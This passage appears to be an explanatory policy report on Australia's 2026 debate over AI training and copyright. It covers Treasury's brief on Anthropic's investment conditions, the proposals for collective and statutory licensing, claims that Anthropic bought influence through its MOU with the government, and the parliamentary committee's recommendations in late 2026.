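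Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of material. A text and data mining exception would let developers copy protected works to train AI without the owners' permission. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, raised the idea in an interim report in 2025. Creative and media companies objected strongly, and in October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception.

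The Commission's final report was more cautious. According to Treasury, it recommended that the government spend three years watching how AI developers and copyright owners deal with each other, and act only if the uncertainty about training remained. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, overstates this recommendation by describing it as a three-year delay before new exceptions. The Commission did not say that exceptions should follow.

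On 1 April 2026, the day Amodei signed the MOU, the government tabled its response to a Senate committee's report on AI. Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reproduces the passage on copyright, in which the government repeated that it was not considering the exception AI developers had sought.

### What Treasury told Chalmers

Treasury finished its brief for Chalmers's meeting with Amodei on 30 March, and it became public on 13 July. AFP's report on the brief, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*, says Amodei had requested the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform". Sellitto's emailed request had mentioned computing capacity but not copyright, so officials presumably learned that Amodei wanted to discuss copyright another way.

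Before the meeting, officials wrote that they expected Anthropic to say its investment in developing models, and in related infrastructure such as data centres, was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". This is good evidence of how they understood the company's position, but it does not record what Amodei said at the meeting, and no minutes appear to be public.

Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*, citing the *Australian Financial Review*, puts the proposed investment at US$15 billion, or A$21.6 billion. AFP's report does not give a figure, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a plan from which to calculate one. For comparison, one of the four buildings in the A$32 billion Western Downs campus would be worth about A$8 billion, a little over a third of the reported sum. But Anthropic is renting its building, so its own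 spending could be quite different.

Australasian Lawyer adds that Anthropic wanted certainty about what it might owe and did not ask for a complete exemption from copyright. "Clarity" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the Australian rule is already fairly clear that a developer that trains in Australia needs permission. Anthropic lacked a practical way to get permission for everything it wanted to use at a predictable cost.

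Anthropic told officials that the difficulty was a "long tail" of small copyright owners. This is a real problem, because a developer won't pay A$50 to trace the author of an old forum post if the right to use the post is worth A$1. But the argument does not apply to large owners such as newspaper groups and record labels, and Treasury advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating licences with them.

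Officials also disputed Anthropic's account of American law. Amodei had argued publicly that training counts as "fair use", an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Treasury called the question unsettled and counted 81 American lawsuits about AI and copyright as of February 2026. In one of these, against Anthropic, a judge found that training on lawfully acquired books did not infringe copyright but that using pirated copies did. Australasian Lawyer reports that the company settled for US$1.5 billion, about US$3,000 for each of 500,000 books. Other American judges may disagree with the ruling, but under it a developer has to buy the books and needs no separate licence to train on them, which is much easier than meeting the Australian requirement.

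The British government was also hesitant. On 18 March it had backed away from its preferred plan, an exception that would have let copyright owners opt out. It said it would not change the law until it was confident the change would help.

Amodei's public warnings at Parliament House on 1 April were about autocracies. Officials' views on what the company wanted from the visit did not become public for more than three months.

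### The licensing options

By the time of the brief, the Attorney-General's Department had consulted a group of creative, media, academic and technology organisations on alternatives to a copyright exception and received 57 submissions. The department asked about keeping voluntary licences and about two kinds of collective scheme, in which developers would pay without needing each owner's permission.

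On 15 September, Pocock, the independent senator, tabled screenshots of a confidential government paper called "AI on Australian Terms". The third and fourth rows of this table show the paper's two proposals.

| Option | Whose agreement a developer needs | Can one creator refuse? | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licences, as now | Each copyright owner | Yes | Owners who sign |
| Statutory licence | Nobody's, because the law gives permission | Generally not | Owners, at a set rate |
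| Minimum number of deals | Enough large rights companies | Only by digitally protecting the work | Companies that sign; unclear for everyone else |
| Extended collective licence | The organisation for each industry, which also licenses work by non-members | Only by digitally protecting the work | Members and, in principle, non-members |
| Text and data mining exception | Nobody's | Only if the law adds an opt-out | Nobody |

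In November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) described one of the government's two options as a central fund for creators that AI companies would have to pay into. Either the collective proposal had changed by then or reporters described the same scheme differently.

Collective licensing is the best way to cover the many small rights holders. Radio stations already pay a music society instead of tracing every songwriter they play. Unusually, under the September proposal an organisation could also license the work of people who had never joined it. A poet who had never heard of the scheme might find that a developer had lawfully trained on her work, and would then have to work out whom to ask for payment.

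Both proposals are hard to reconcile with what Albanese had promised two months earlier. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quotes him as saying that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", and he said this included control of the price. Under both proposals an artist could keep work out of training, but only by knowing about the rule and protecting every copy. A songwriter cannot do that for lyrics that fans have posted on their own websites. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

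Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description is right about the default, since developers could use unprotected work without asking its owner. But it omits that both proposals would require developers to sign deals first, whereas an exception would not require them to pay anyone.

### What creators and developers want

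Artists and publishers mostly want the government to keep current copyright law and enforce it. A delegation that included musicians, authors and the Australian Publishers Association went to Parliament House on 1 July. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said that AI companies were offering "chump change", according to ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026). AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) reported that an open letter from the campaign had more than 7,000 signatures. In May, eighteen media and creative organisations, including News Corp and Nine Entertainment, had argued that licensing deals with AI developers were proving workable.

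The music rights body APRA AMCOS told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This is hard to reconcile with Treasury's advice that Anthropic should "continue engaging" with large copyright owners, unless that engagement took place overseas or had not reached a formal request. Anthropic could settle this by naming the Australian owners it has approached.

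The developers reply that they cannot make a separate agreement with every creator. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator who led the work on the code that made Google and Meta pay Australian news publishers, rejects this. He points out that supermarkets, Spotify and Netflix deal with far more suppliers. The comparison works well for record labels and news groups but less well for millions of small websites, since supermarkets do not need contracts with home gardeners. Spotify also gets much of its music through labels and collecting societies, so its example arguably supports voluntary collective licensing more than individual deals.

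Sims also warned that overseas owners could challenge the proposals under the constitution, which requires "just terms" when the Commonwealth acquires property. In a letter to Albanese on 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition argued that a fund only for Australians would also breach the free trade agreement with the United States. If the coalition is right, the government would have to open the fund to foreign owners, and much of the money would probably leave the country. The coalition also claims that major overseas markets might shut out models trained in Australia under such a scheme. This seems less likely, at least in the United States, where the White House considers training on copyrighted material lawful.

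### The charge that Anthropic bought influence

Sims and Pocock have accused AI companies of offering investment in return for weaker copyright. Pocock alleged in July that ministers were considering a copyright carve-out in exchange for at least A$50 billion in data centres and about A$350 million a year for a creative fund, and called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The government said the allegation was inaccurate.

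Neither accusation depends on the MOU. To show that the memorandum helped Anthropic to buy influence, a critic would need to establish four things:

1. Anthropic wanted a change in copyright policy and used investment as leverage.
2. The MOU gave it access or goodwill that it would not otherwise have had.
3. The government then moved towards what the company wanted.
4. The MOU was one of the reasons.

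There is strong evidence that Anthropic used its investment as leverage. Besides the Treasury brief, So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic was pushing to be able to train legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange. Stanciuc (2026) named it in *Australia AI copyright fight* among the companies offering billions in data centres in exchange for a copyright exemption. A company is entitled to tell a government what its investment depends on, but Anthropic clearly cared about the law.

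The evidence is mixed on whether the MOU gave Anthropic better access to the government. The signing brought Amodei a day of meetings with ministers. Australasian Lawyer reports that Ayres and Charlton were more receptive to the investment case than Rowland and Burke, who is also the arts minister. Nine days before the signing, Charlton had said that copyright laws were "not working" in the AI age. But a company that might spend billions can get meetings without a memorandum. Charlton had first met Anthropic well before the MOU. OpenAI signed neither of the April memoranda, yet its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly met Australian officials in September and raised the same "copyright barriers".

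The federal register of lobbyists lists the clients of outside lobbying firms, so anyone can check which firms act for Anthropic. It does not cover a company's own employees, so it would not list Sellitto or the public affairs staff Anthropic was recruiting in Australia.

The government changed its position. In April it was still telling creators that it had given them certainty, and by September it was consulting on two ways to allow AI training by default. But the Attorney-General's Department had asked about collective schemes before the government and Anthropic signed the MOU, so the government was already looking for a compromise.

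The claim that the MOU caused the change is the weakest part of the case. The MOU has no copyright clause and rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions. Rowland, who is responsible for copyright, did not sign it. At the end of March, Anthropic was not a member of the department's consultation group and had made no submission to it, although a company with a meeting in the Treasurer's office may not need to make one. A simpler explanation is that ministers expected as much as A$150 billion of data centre investment over the next decade, far more than the value of the API credits, and several companies were asking for the same thing.

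The September lease is evidence against the charge, but not conclusive evidence. Anthropic committed to a large Australian building before the dispute was resolved and before it had the legal change it wanted. Its condition may have applied only to training, or may have been partly a bargaining position. However, Crisafulli announced the lease the day after Pocock tabled the government's proposals, and by then Anthropic may have thought the law was likely to change in its favour.

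On the public evidence, Anthropic lobbied seriously on copyright and the MOU made little difference to the result. Better evidence would come from correspondence between the Attorney-General's Department and Anthropic from April to September, and from a list of ministers' meetings with the company where copyright came up. The government could publish that list without waiting for a request, and has good reason to, because two of its ministers negotiated a partnership with a company that was seeking a change in the law.

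### Reform in December 2026

No change to the law had passed by early December. On 24 November, a joint parliamentary committee set up in August recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when AI companies train large language models in Australia. It also called for strong penalties for companies that do not comply, and for more openness about training data. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it.

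Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, points out that the committee did not explain how payment would work. This leaves open the main disagreement, over whether artists can refuse the use of their work or can only charge for it. Both sides can find support in the report. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) includes a summary saying that the music industry still opposes any change, while APRA AMCOS, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

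A court may decide the question of permission before Parliament does. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action over AI training and named Anthropic among the developers it might sue. Such a case would face an early difficulty if the developers copied the works overseas, because the creators would have to show that something the developers did in Australia broke Australian law.

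Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027. In March the technology industry was privately warning that the opportunity for investment could close within 18 months, or by around September 2027. Companies that want a quick decision have an interest in setting such a deadline. Anthropic's lease suggests that at least some investment will go ahead without a quick decision.

Until the law changes, officials can cite clause 1.3 of the MOU, in which Anthropic commits to upholding Australia's laws. Lobbying for a different law is consistent with that clause, but training on unlicensed Australian works in a Queensland data centre generally would not be. The industry department could ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that it will use the first building only to run models, and to give notice before changing that use.
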